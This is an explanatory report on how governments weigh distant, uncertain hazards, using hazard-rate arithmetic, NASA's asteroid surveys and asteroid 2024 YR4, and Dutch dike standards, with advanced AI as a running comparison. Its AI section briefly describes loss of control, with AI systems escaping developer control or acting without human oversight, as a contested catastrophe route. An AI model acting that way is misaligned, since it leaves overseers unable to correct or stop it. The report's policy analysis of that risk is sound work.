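# Policy responses to AI risks with uncertain and distant expected timelines

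## What it means for a hazard to be distant and uncertain

Governments sometimes pay for protection against disasters that will probably not happen while the people deciding are in office. The Dutch raise dikes against storms that few residents will see, space agencies search the sky for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and standards bodies are replacing today's encryption because a future quantum computer could break it. In recent years governments have argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence is a hazard of the same kind. In each case the cost and the political trouble come now, while much of any benefit comes during someone else's term or lifetime.

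A rough yardstick for "distant" is the policy generation, the 20 to 25 years or so that one cohort of officials and the laws they make remain in place. The term has no legal standing, but legislatures sometimes consider risks on a similar scale. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, for example, the US Congress asked for an assessment of the next 30 years, and the research organisation RAND (2024) wrote a report for the government in response. Whether AI is distant by this yardstick is disputed, since respected forecasts of advanced AI, as of December 2026, range from 2027 to about 2050 and later.

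The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a large asteroid is a hazard whatever its orbit, but the risk it poses depends on the odds of a collision and on what it would hit.

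### One date and the spread around it

Forecasters usually summarize their view as a median arrival date, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. The median does not show how the probability is spread before or after that date.

Suppose two hazards each have a median date 25 years away. One is a dam that engineers expect to fail between year 20 and year 30, with each year equally likely. The other is an earthquake that has the same chance of striking every year. A defence that takes ten years to build will be ready before the dam fails, but it has about a one in four chance of coming too late for the earthquake (the arithmetic is below). The two hazards differ in their spread, meaning the range of dates that carry serious probability. Forecasters often give the spread as an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and 10% that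 it comes later or never.

The range of dates in a forecast can be very wide and lopsided. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median for AI that matches top human experts is 2030 but whose 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord argues that if this forecast is shortened to "four years", almost everyone will hear "between three and five". A sharp policymaker who heard the whole forecast would understand that such AI could arrive next year, six presidential terms from now, or outside that range altogether.

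People misread median forecasts in two ways. Some treat the median date as a deadline after which nothing counts. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes people who drop a promising project because it would not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. Officials are more likely to assume there is no danger before the median date. Ord's example is a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. No eruption is much more likely, and the experts would call it credible, but a mayor who plans only for that outcome is making a serious mistake.

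The hazard rate is a more useful number than the median. It is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries developed the idea to model human mortality, according to *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, and reliability engineers adopted it for machine parts in the mid-twentieth century. The rate can rise over time, as it does for a person growing old, or it can fall or stay flat.

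In the best case, such rates come from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Floods are the standard example. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs more than 7,500 river gauges. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that its scientists use the highest flow from each year of a gauge's record to estimate the yearly chance of a flood of any given size. A "100-year flood" is one with a 1% chance in any year. Such floods don't come at regular intervals, despite what the name suggests. On one Illinois river, the "10-year floods" of the past century came anywhere from 4 to 28 years apart. The risk is also less remote than the name implies, since a house on the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

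### A hazard with a median 25 years away

The same arithmetic works for any hazard with a constant rate. NIST's *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formulas. If the hazard rate is λ per year, the chance that the event has happened by year t is 1 − e^(−λt), and the median time is 0.693/λ. A median of 25 years, or one policy generation, gives λ = 0.0277, or about 2.8% a year. The chance within any single year is slightly lower, at 2.7%, because the formula applies the rate continuously rather than once a year. The chance that the event has not happened halves every 25 years.

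| Years from now | Chance the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 15 | 34% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 75% |

The chance of acting too late also depends on lead time, which is how long a protective measure takes from decision to working order. If the lead time is ten years and the government starts today, there is a 24% chance that the event arrives first. If the government waits five years, the protection is ready in year 15 and that chance rises to 34%. The delay adds about ten percentage points, or roughly two for each year. Finding a way to build the same protection in five years would help slightly more than avoiding the delay, since it would cut the 24% to 13%. These figures assume that half-built protection is useless, which is about right for a dike with a gap in it but too pessimistic for a half-trained corps of inspectors.

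Under a constant rate, waiting also leaves the estimates unchanged. If five years pass without the event, officials who repeat the calculation will again get a median of 25 years until the event and a 24% chance of being too late if they start at once. As *Hazard, Survival and Duration* puts it, time already spent waiting "has no statistical effect upon future waiting times". The reasoning that persuaded one government to postpone therefore applies equally to the next, and governments can keep postponing on the same grounds until the event happens. Each government with a five-year term can truthfully say there is an 87% chance that the event won't happen during its term, but the chance that it will happen during one of five consecutive terms is 50%.

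None of this shows that the government should build. That depends on what the protection costs and what the event would destroy.

A constant rate is a simplification that fits some hazards badly. According to NIST, it suits the long middle stretch of a machine's life, after early faults have shown up and before parts wear out. It also suits some natural processes, such as the arrival of cosmic rays. When a rate changes over time, engineers can divide the period into short stretches and give each its own constant rate, which can change the advice considerably. Keep the median at 25 years, but suppose that the event cannot happen in the first ten years and has a constant rate after that. If a ten-year programme starts today, the protection will be ready just as the danger begins. Waiting five years creates a 21% chance of being too late, so the delay adds twice as much risk as it did before.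 Suppose instead that a large part of the probability falls in the next five years. A ten-year programme will be too late for that part even if it starts now, and only quicker measures can help with it.

The formula has another built-in assumption, which is that the event happens eventually. Some feared events never will.

### Three kinds of distance

Hazards can be far away for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what a government can learn by waiting.

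Asteroid strikes and great floods are random events that could happen in any year. They are "distant" only because they are rare. The constant-rate model fits them fairly well, and physical records often supply a base rate. A decade without one is no evidence that the danger has passed or that another is "due". But the rates can change over time. USGS warns that paving over a river basin, building a reservoir or a shift in the climate can change the size of a 100-year flood.

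Climate change is already causing harm, and the damage grows as greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere, so the worst of it is distant. It is therefore more useful to ask how much damage will occur by a given date than to ask when climate change will happen. Delay also makes the hazard itself worse, because each year of waiting adds to the stock of gases that causes the damage, whereas waiting does not change an asteroid.

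Large quantum computers and advanced AI have no base rate of their own because people are still trying to build them. The hazard rate presumably starts low and climbs as the work advances, and it could drop again if the work stalls. It also depends on human decisions, some of which depend on the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, the prediction that computer chips would keep improving at a steady pace. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace. Unlike an asteroid's orbit, a technology's arrival date may well move when enough investors, engineers or regulators believe the forecast.

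### What would arrive, and what would go wrong

With AI, it is also hard to say what the event is. Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, but definitions differ. Bengio and colleagues require performance equal to or better than a human's on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", while Sarma and colleagues require only most economically valuable work across a wide range of fields, an easier test. In Forethought's essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud, and they only start to argue over whether they are in it yet when the mist begins to close around them. He thinks AI has reached that stage.

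Sarma and colleagues point out that even with an agreed definition, there are three separate dates: when a system with the capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that made it; when people use it widely; and when its effects on the economy or security become large enough to measure. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads much faster, so the gap for AI may be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

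"Catastrophe" also has a wide range of meanings. The US act of 2022 reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that would end in human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). California's legislature set a far lower threshold in a 2025 law on the developers of the largest AI models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars of property, where the AI model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, has carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or has escaped its developer's or user's control. That threshold is sensible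 for a reporting law, but the long-range argument about AI is mostly about harm on the global scale. In what follows, "AI catastrophe" therefore means global catastrophic harm in which an AI system is a material cause.

Experts disagree about whether such a hazard could occur at all. The most contested route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility", which is closer to the sceptics' view, but still recommends continued monitoring of the abilities that would make loss of control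 possible.

Forecasting AGI is therefore different from forecasting catastrophe. AGI could arrive without causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe could also come first, because a system well short of general intelligence might still be dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research, as Sarma and colleagues note. A government that treats the median date for AGI as the start of the danger makes two mistakes, because AGI could arrive before or after that date and the danger might not start with AGI.

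### Four questions for any hazard

A government needs to know the same four things about any hazard, whether it is deciding on a dike, an asteroid search or an AI law.

1. How likely is it, and when? A base rate answers this best, where one exists. Where none does, the answer is somebody's judgment, and the spread and the near-term hazard rate are worth more than the median.
2. How bad would it be? The number of deaths matters, and so does whether anyone could repair the damage afterwards. (How much less a harm should count for coming later, if it should count for less at all, is a separate dispute among economists and philosophers.)
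3. How long does protection take? Lead times are not only a matter of concrete and steel. Sarma and colleagues observe that stronger unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can carry between jobs would need years of legislative and administrative work before they could cushion a wave of AI-driven job losses.
4. Will there be warning? What counts is whether the warning comes earlier than the lead time. With fifteen years' notice and a ten-year building programme, a government can afford to wait for the notice. With two years' notice it has to start before it knows.

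The last question is the hardest to answer for a technology. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest measures will still be available. Bengio and colleagues write more cautiously that managing a possible loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation", and that the risk's likelihood, nature and timing are all unusually ambiguous. A warning also helps only if people recognise it. Sarma and colleagues remark that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy very much.

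## Asteroid impacts: searching for a hazard with a known frequency

With a good enough catalogue of orbits, astronomers can predict an asteroid impact decades ahead. The US Congress treated this as a reason to act. In 2008 findings printed in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, it noted that asteroid impacts, unlike earthquakes and hurricanes, can be predicted early enough for people to avoid the disaster, and that removing the threat of a collision takes decades.

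By then the United States had been funding an asteroid search for years, although a large impact was very unlikely in any one president's term. The case for funding it came from multiplying how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth by how many people each impact would kill.

### How often asteroids hit

Erosion has erased most of the Earth's old craters. The Moon still has its old ones, so astronomers can count lunar craters by size and infer how many asteroids of each size pass through this part of the solar system. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker was among the first to do this.

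Sky surveys provide another estimate, but astronomers must also estimate how many asteroids nobody has found. One way is to look at repeat sightings. If 60 of every 100 asteroids of a given size that a telescope detects this year were already in the catalogue when the year began, the catalogue held roughly 60% of all asteroids of that size at that point. Astronomers can also calculate what share of asteroids a telescope should detect, and scale up from the number it did detect.

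In 2002 NASA asked a team of astronomers and engineers whether its search should extend to smaller asteroids. The team's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) compared the available estimates of how many asteroids there are of each size and adopted a single curve, on which the number rises about fivefold each time the diameter halves. An asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. One 50 to 100 metres across, just large enough to do damage through the atmosphere, arrives about once in a thousand years. The object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 was about that size.

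These frequencies are less certain than they appear. The team's formula implies about 96,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres, but the current estimate is around 25,000, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. The true number has hardly changed since 2003, but astronomers have got better at estimating it.

### From frequency to expected deaths

The team's calculation for asteroids about 79 metres across, the size that contributes most to expected deaths from blasts on land, goes as follows.

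1. About 42,900 asteroids of roughly this size have orbits that pass close to the Earth's. Each has a yearly chance of hitting of 8.4 in a billion, which gives 0.00036 impacts a year, or one every 2,800 years.
2. The blast destroys everything within 24.7 kilometres. That circle covers 0.000375% of the Earth's surface.
3. If the 6 billion people then alive were spread evenly over the globe, oceans included, about 22,500 of them would be inside the circle.
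4. Multiplying 0.00036 by 22,500 gives 8.1 expected deaths a year.

No actual year looks like this. The team found that only about a quarter of impacts would kill anyone, and a rare hit on a crowded region would kill far more than 22,500 people.

The same method gives the figures below, which leave out tsunamis. Each row covers a narrow band of sizes.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Deaths in an average impact | Expected deaths per year |
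|---|---|---|---|
| 79 m | 2,800 years | 22,500 | 8 |
| 250 m | 42,000 years | 106,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 km | 1.1 million years | 1.7 million | 1.5 |
| 2 km | 5.6 million years | 1.2 billion | 214 |
| 5 km | 50 million years | 3.6 billion | 73 |

The jump between one and two kilometres occurs because an impact above a certain size would disrupt the climate worldwide. The team assumed that this disruption would kill 10% of humanity at 1.6 kilometres, rising to 90% at 10 kilometres. Those percentages are partly guesswork. Shifting the whole scale by a factor of four in impact energy, in either direction, changed the expected deaths from global effects from about 1,000 a year to about 320 or 3,100. Nobody has observed such an impact, so the death toll is much harder to estimate than the frequency.

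### Paying for the search

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across. The impact of a smaller object could devastate a region but was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. The estimate at the time was that such a catastrophe happened about once in a million years and could kill a billion people or more, an average of a thousand deaths a year.

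The search cost little by comparison. Carl Pilcher, a NASA science director, told a House subcommittee that May that the agency had been spending $1 million to $1.5 million a year and finding objects at barely a tenth of the necessary rate. NASA committed more than $3 million that year. By 2009 it was close to the goal, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010).

The case for a second search depended on the risk that remained after the first. The 2003 team estimated this risk at about 300 casualties a year, with a range from 81 to 1,105. Tsunamis accounted for more than half of the central estimate, but the team expected most people to escape them and used tsunami "casualties" as a stand-in for damaged property.

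To compare this with the price of telescopes, the team converted it into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The team scaled the US figure of about $7 million down to $1.6 million to match average world incomes, then added $98,000 per person for lost property and output.

For each size of asteroid, the yearly benefit of a catalogue is C × (P + I), where C is the share of asteroids found, P is the expected yearly loss of life, valued in dollars, and I is the expected yearly loss of property. A telescope might also spot an uncatalogued asteroid days or months before it hit, in time to evacuate people but not to save buildings. That adds W × (1 − C) × P, where W is the chance of spotting it.

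NASA's team made this calculation for 28 possible search systems. By its central estimates, each would repay its full cost in its first year of operation. The team recommended cataloguing 90% of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres, which would remove 90% of the risk from asteroids under a kilometre. The search would take 7 to 20 years and cost $236 million to $397 million.

The calculation was generous in counting a loss as avoided once astronomers had found the asteroid. This assumes that somebody could then deflect it and leaves out the cost of doing so. The team also gave benefits a century away the same inflation-adjusted value as benefits today. That overstates the long-run returns, but makes no difference to a system that pays for itself in a year.

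In 2005 Congress adopted the 140-metre threshold and gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least that large. A very favourable cost-benefit study was enough to get the target into law, but for years it did not secure funding. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the administration had not asked for new funds and Congress had not provided any. The deadline passed in December 2020, and astronomers have still found fewer than half of the objects.

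In 2022 Congress acknowledged the failure and told NASA to have a dedicated space telescope, NEO Surveyor, ready by March 2026 or the earliest practicable date (U.S. Code). The telescope will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it can find very dark ones and search closer to the Sun. NASA's approved budget for it is about $1.2 billion. GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in July 2026 that the project's latest estimates were below its approved plan. NASA (2026) reported in late October that the spacecraft was still in development. Launch is planned for September 2027 and the survey will last at least five years, so it will finish in late 2032 at the earliest.

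The economic case has also weakened. The 2003 team estimated that a half-metre space telescope, at a similar distance from the Earth to NEO Surveyor, would cost about $250 million and return 18 times its cost in ten years and 164 times in a century. NEO Surveyor costs nearly five times as much, and there seem to be only about a quarter as many asteroids of the relevant size as was thought then. A crude adjustment for both changes, ignoring inflation, suggests that the project would roughly break even in ten years and return about nine times its cost in a century. That is still a good investment, but no longer one that pays off under almost any assumptions.

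### What a catalogue buys

Finding an asteroid does not make it any less likely to hit the Earth. What the search buys is mostly information.

On the 2003 figures, about 20,000 potentially hazardous objects are larger than 140 metres. If each has an 8.4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth per year, the chance that at least one hits in the next century is about 1.7%. With today's lower count, it would be nearer 0.4%. Without a catalogue, governments cannot tell which object, if any, they need to deflect. A complete catalogue would very probably show that none of these objects will hit in the next hundred years. Otherwise, it would identify the asteroid and the date of impact. Once the orbits are known, governments need to pay for a deflection only if one of the objects is dangerous.

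Finding hazardous asteroids is much less useful if nobody can act on the findings. NASA tested one way to deflect an asteroid in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. Each orbit had taken just under 12 hours, and the collision shortened that by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million. Although this was only one test on one asteroid, it made the 2003 team's assumption about deflection much easier to defend.

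Decades of warning are much better than months because a deflection has more time to change the asteroid's position. By the simplest estimate, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second shifts its position by only about 300 kilometres after a year, but by more than 6,000 kilometres, roughly the Earth's radius, after twenty. With a few months' notice, evacuation may be the only option.

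The search can't give as much warning of long-period comets, which arrive from the outer solar system. Astronomers would probably discover a dangerous one only months before a collision. The 2003 team left these comets out of its goal because they make up about 1% of the total risk. Among the very largest impacts, though, comets may be nearly as common as asteroids.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers and space agencies have also agreed in advance on what to do when they find an object that looks dangerous. They use triggers, which are predefined, observable conditions that start a decision or a measure. For example, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers set up on a UN recommendation, issues a formal warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, discussed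 below, uses triggers for flood defences.

On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4, probably 40 to 90 metres across. A month later, orbit specialists at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at 1.3%. On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent a notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), to the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies plan how they might deflect an asteroid. The notice described a possible impact zone from the eastern Pacific to South Asia and said the blast could cause damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact site.

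More expensive responses had stricter conditions. The advisory group deals with asteroids larger than 50 metres that have more than a 1% chance of impact, according to Xataka On's *The probability of an impact from asteroid 2024 YR4 has increased*, and nobody yet knew whether 2024 YR4 was that large. ESA, which chairs the group, said that if the probability stayed above 1%, the group would make recommendations to the UN and might start comparing spacecraft missions. In early February, IAWN (2025) decided to issue another notice if the probability passed 10% (the agreed threshold for planning on the ground), fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

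The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% in February 2025. By 24 February, it had dropped to 0.004%, with no significant chance of an impact in the next century (IAWN, 2025). An impact on the Moon remained possible until March 2026, when observations from the Webb space telescope ruled it out, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

Estimates of impact probability normally rise and then collapse as observations improve, though this can look like a false alarm. Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long that includes the Earth. The chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. The next observations will probably shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance falls to almost nothing. If the asteroid is going to hit,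 the probability keeps rising. The January notice had said that the probability for the real asteroid might reach a few tens of percent but would more likely drop back below 1%.

The triggers worked well here, partly because astronomers had an answer within weeks and the first responses, telescope time and meetings, cost little. With a less convenient orbit, the probability might still have been 3% in April 2025. The choice would then have been much harder, because astronomers could not have observed the asteroid from the ground again until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. DART took about five years from the start of preliminary design to the collision. Waiting for certainty might therefore have left too little time for a mission, so governments would have had to start preparing one that had a 97% chance of being unnecessary.

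### Why the arithmetic works for asteroids

The expected-deaths calculation needs a stable base rate. The rate of impacts barely changes over human lifetimes, so craters millions of years old are evidence about the next century, and astronomers can correct a mistake in the estimate with better telescopes. A passing star could send a shower of comets towards the Earth, but the 2003 team judged that such showers happen on a timescale far longer than a century.

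Asteroids also don't react to policy or forecasts the way the arrival date of a new technology does, so the orbits that astronomers calculated in 2009 are still useful today.

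## Dutch dikes: choosing a level of protection against rare floods

On 1 February 1953 a North Sea storm flooded the southwestern Netherlands. The sea broke the dikes in 67 places, covered more than 150,000 hectares and killed over 1,800 people. The government quickly appointed a group of hydraulic engineers, the Delta Commission, to prevent a repeat. The commission advised closing four of the region's six sea inlets. The entrances to the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp needed to stay open, so the dikes along them had to be raised.

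The commission then had to decide how much higher to build the dikes. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record at that spot, according to *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* by the mathematician David van Dantzig (1956). In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder studied fifty years of high tides and found that higher levels became steadily rarer, with no sign of a maximum. A government committee appointed in 1940 also concluded that floods have no practical upper limit. No dike can therefore be perfectly safe, and somebody has to choose how much risk to accept. In 1953 Dutch dikes still had no specified safety level, according to *Optimization Example*, a textbook chapter from Delft University of Technology.

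### Van Dantzig's model

In October 1953 the director of Delft's Hydraulic Laboratory put the problem to van Dantzig's institute in Amsterdam, which had a provisional answer by December. The simplest version of the model concerns one low-lying area with dikes of equal height all round. If the sea rises above a critical level, the dikes break and the area loses everything; otherwise it loses nothing. The aim is to find how many metres, X, to add to the dikes to make the total cost as low as possible.

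1. Let p be the yearly chance of a flood with the present dikes. Raising them by X metres cuts that chance to p × e^(−aX), where a measures how quickly higher sea levels become rarer.
2. Let V be the value of everything behind the dikes. The expected loss is then V × p × e^(−aX) per year.
3. Let d be the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later loss counts for less. All future expected losses together are worth V × p × e^(−aX) / d today. That is the sum which, invested at the rate d, would cover the expected loss every year for ever.
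4. Building costs a fixed amount plus k for each metre, so the total to minimise is the fixed amount + kX + V × p × e^(−aX) / d.
5. At the best height, one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the flood losses it prevents. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = a × p × V × e^(−aX) / d, and solving for X gives:

X* = (1/a) × ln(a × p × V / (d × k))

Van Dantzig's cautious figures for the coast were a = 2.6 per metre, p = 0.0038 (about 1 in 263), V = 10 billion guilders and k = 42 million guilders per metre. He set d, the interest rate minus the expected growth in wealth, at 2%. These figures give X* = (1/2.6) × ln(118), or 1.83 metres. The critical sea level would rise from 4.25 metres to about 6.1 metres. The table leaves out the fixed cost of building.

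| Metres added | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost (million guilders) | Future flood losses (million guilders) | Total (million guilders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 263 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 1 in 3,500 | 42 | 141 | 183 |
| 1.83 | 1 in 31,000 | 77 | 16 | 93 |
| 3 | 1 in 640,000 | 126 | 1 | 127 |

Building a dike too low costs more than building it too high. A dike 83 centimetres too low adds 90 million guilders to the total, while one 1.17 metres too high adds only 34 million.

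The formula also gives the best flood chance, d × k / (a × V). The present flood chance p affects how much dike the country must add but not this target, which depends on what protection costs and the value of what the dike protects. An area with ten times as much to lose should have a tenth of the flood chance.

The same reasoning applies to an area that grows richer. Van Dantzig allowed for growth, but in his solution each round of building restored the same flood chance. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), the economist Carel Eijgenraam argued that when the economy is growing, the expected yearly loss should instead stay within a constant range. The flood chance then has to fall as the value behind the dikes rises.

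Van Dantzig acknowledged that some of his inputs were weak. He found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one moment, an objection that matters even more for climate change. He also had no good way to value lives. Doubling the material losses of the 1953 flood to account for the deaths would have valued each life at nearly a million guilders, far more than he thought any general rule could justify. But the values that seemed acceptable would have added almost nothing to the height of the dikes. He multiplied material losses by two to account for lives and other losses that have no price, which adds 27 centimetres to the best height. He wrote that the responsible authorities should choose this factor, not scientists.

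### From the formula to legal standards

For central Holland, the most populous part of the coast, the Delta Commission chose a sea level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. It set looser standards for less populous areas. On van Dantzig's fitted line, the 1 in 10,000 level at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, is about 5 metres, while he considered 6 metres reasonably safe. Even the strictest Dutch standard was therefore looser than the one he derived from his model.

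These standards set the water level a dike had to withstand. They did not directly limit the chance of a flood, since a dike can fail well before water reaches the top, for instance when water seeps underneath and washes out the soil. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* cites a 2014 national study that found flood chances on the order of 1 in 100 per year, and gives this as part of the reason the law changed. Since 2017 the standards have limited the chance of flooding itself, counting all the ways a dike can fail.

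The new standards rest on three tests. The first limits individual risk. By 2050, nobody living behind a dike should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. So if a flood would kill one in every hundred residents of a neighbourhood, after allowing for evacuation, its dikes must keep the chance of a flood to 1 in 1,000 per year or less. The second test is a cost-benefit analysis developed from van Dantzig's, which can justify more protection where there is a lot of property. The third is group risk, which requires stricter standards where a single flood could kill many people. Without it, a village and a city whose residents face the same individual risk would get the same protection, although a flood in the city could be a national disaster.

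The cost-benefit analysis led to less building than the second Delta Committee had recommended. In 2008 the committee called for standards at least ten times stricter, to compensate for the growth in population and wealth since 1953. The dike improvements would have cost about €11.5 billion. Eijgenraam and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, calculated efficient standards for each area and found that stricter ones were worth the cost in only three regions. The result held when they varied the inputs at random.

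The committee was right that a richer country should accept only a lower chance of flooding, but this did not mean that every area needed the same increase in protection, because the old standards were not all at the best level to begin with. Kind (2014) describes an earlier study that found the existing standards along the Rhine and Meuse were, on average, already economically efficient.

### Extrapolating from 65 years to 10,000

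Reliable tide records at Hook of Holland began in 1888, so in 1953 they covered 65 years. This was too short a period to show the height of a 1 in 10,000 flood directly, so Van Dantzig's colleagues estimated it by extending a line. When Wemelsfelder plotted how often the sea exceeded each height, using a logarithmic scale for the frequency, the points fell close to a straight line. The chance of the sea exceeding a given height halved with every extra 21 centimetres. However, the highest floods tended to lie above the line, and the 1953 flood was an outlier, which suggested that a different type of storm caused the worst floods. The mathematicians reanalysed a group of storms that had followed similar paths and found that the chance halved with every 25 centimetres, with a 95% confidence limit of 26.

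That small correction greatly changes the estimates for rare floods. Suppose engineers build a dike 1.8 metres above the level that the sea exceeds once in 65 years on average. With a halving height of 25 centimetres, its yearly chance of being overtopped is about 1 in 10,000. With the earlier figure of 21 centimetres, it would be about 1 in 25,000. At the confidence limit of 26 centimetres, it would be about 1 in 7,900, which is not much worse than 1 in 10,000. But that limit is valid only if the line stays straight far beyond any flood in the data, and a more precise fit to the recorded floods cannot establish that it does.

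Van Dantzig conceded that there were no grounds for assuming the line would hold in the long run. His first defence of using it was that nobody had a better alternative. Two other standard curves did not improve on the line, and the data showed no sign of a maximum height. Friction might make the very highest levels rarer than the line predicts, in which case the dikes would be safer than the calculation suggests.

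His other defence is stronger because it doesn't depend on the line being right. He looked for a height that would be enough even under the most unfavourable assumptions he considered realistic. Taking the worst value of every input at once gave 6.73 metres, which he thought rather pessimistic. Several more reasonable combinations gave about 6 metres.

The range is narrow because the best height depends on the logarithm of the flood chance. If the true chance is ten times the estimate, the best height rises by 89 centimetres. At 42 million guilders per metre, that costs 37 million, less than 0.4% of the value behind the dikes. The Dutch could therefore insure against a large statistical error at a modest price. A safety margin would help much less against a hazard where each tenfold reduction in risk cost ten times as much as the last.

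### When the sea level rises

Unlike asteroid impacts, coastal floods do not have a stable base rate. Van Dantzig estimated that the dikes were sinking relative to the sea by about 70 centimetres a century, a figure he called very uncertain. The land was subsiding, the dikes were settling, and melting ice in Greenland was raising the sea.

With his value of a, one metre of sea-level rise multiplies the flood chance by about 13. A dike with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure would then have a chance of about 1 in 740, even if storms were no worse than before. Old tide records still help engineers estimate how far a storm can push the water above its normal level, but not what the normal level will be in 2100.

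Van Dantzig proposed raising the dikes at regular intervals by whatever height they had lost. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, which later improved on his model, also found that the best investment plan repeats periodically. A fixed schedule works less well if the sea may rise slowly for decades and then speed up. Planners who build for the fastest rise could waste money, but if they build for the slowest, they could have too little time to catch up. British planners on the Thames dealt with this by tying later decisions to observed conditions, as the next section explains.

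Dutch officials are also trying to keep later options available. The Deltaprogramma (2026), the national water plan, calls for reserving space along all major waters so that future governments can strengthen the dikes. It also calls for preparing early for the second half of this century, when the movable storm surge barriers that close off waterways during storms will reach the end of their working lives. If the sea rises, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam will have to close more often, and each closure stops ships from reaching or leaving the port.

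### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Protection against rare floods is hard to sustain politically because nothing happens when a dike works, and whoever paid for it may have left office long before the storm. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward such spending. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the country's 3,141 counties, excluding Alaska, which does not report votes by county.

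For each election, they measured spending over the previous three years. Their model controlled for permanent differences between counties, nationwide swings in each election, disaster damage and the incumbent party's previous vote. Counties that received more disaster relief gave the president's party more votes. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.

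Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, brought no detectable gain in votes. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one from relief spending. Even projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes.

Yet preparedness spending seems to have been excellent value. A 1% increase, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% reduction in damage over the next election cycle, worth about $49 million, or roughly $7 per dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra put the benefit at about $15 per dollar when they include later years, assuming 4% interest and protection that declines by 6% a year. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

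The $15 is an average over past projects. If officials had already chosen the best ones, the next dollar would save less. But it could save far less and still be worth spending.

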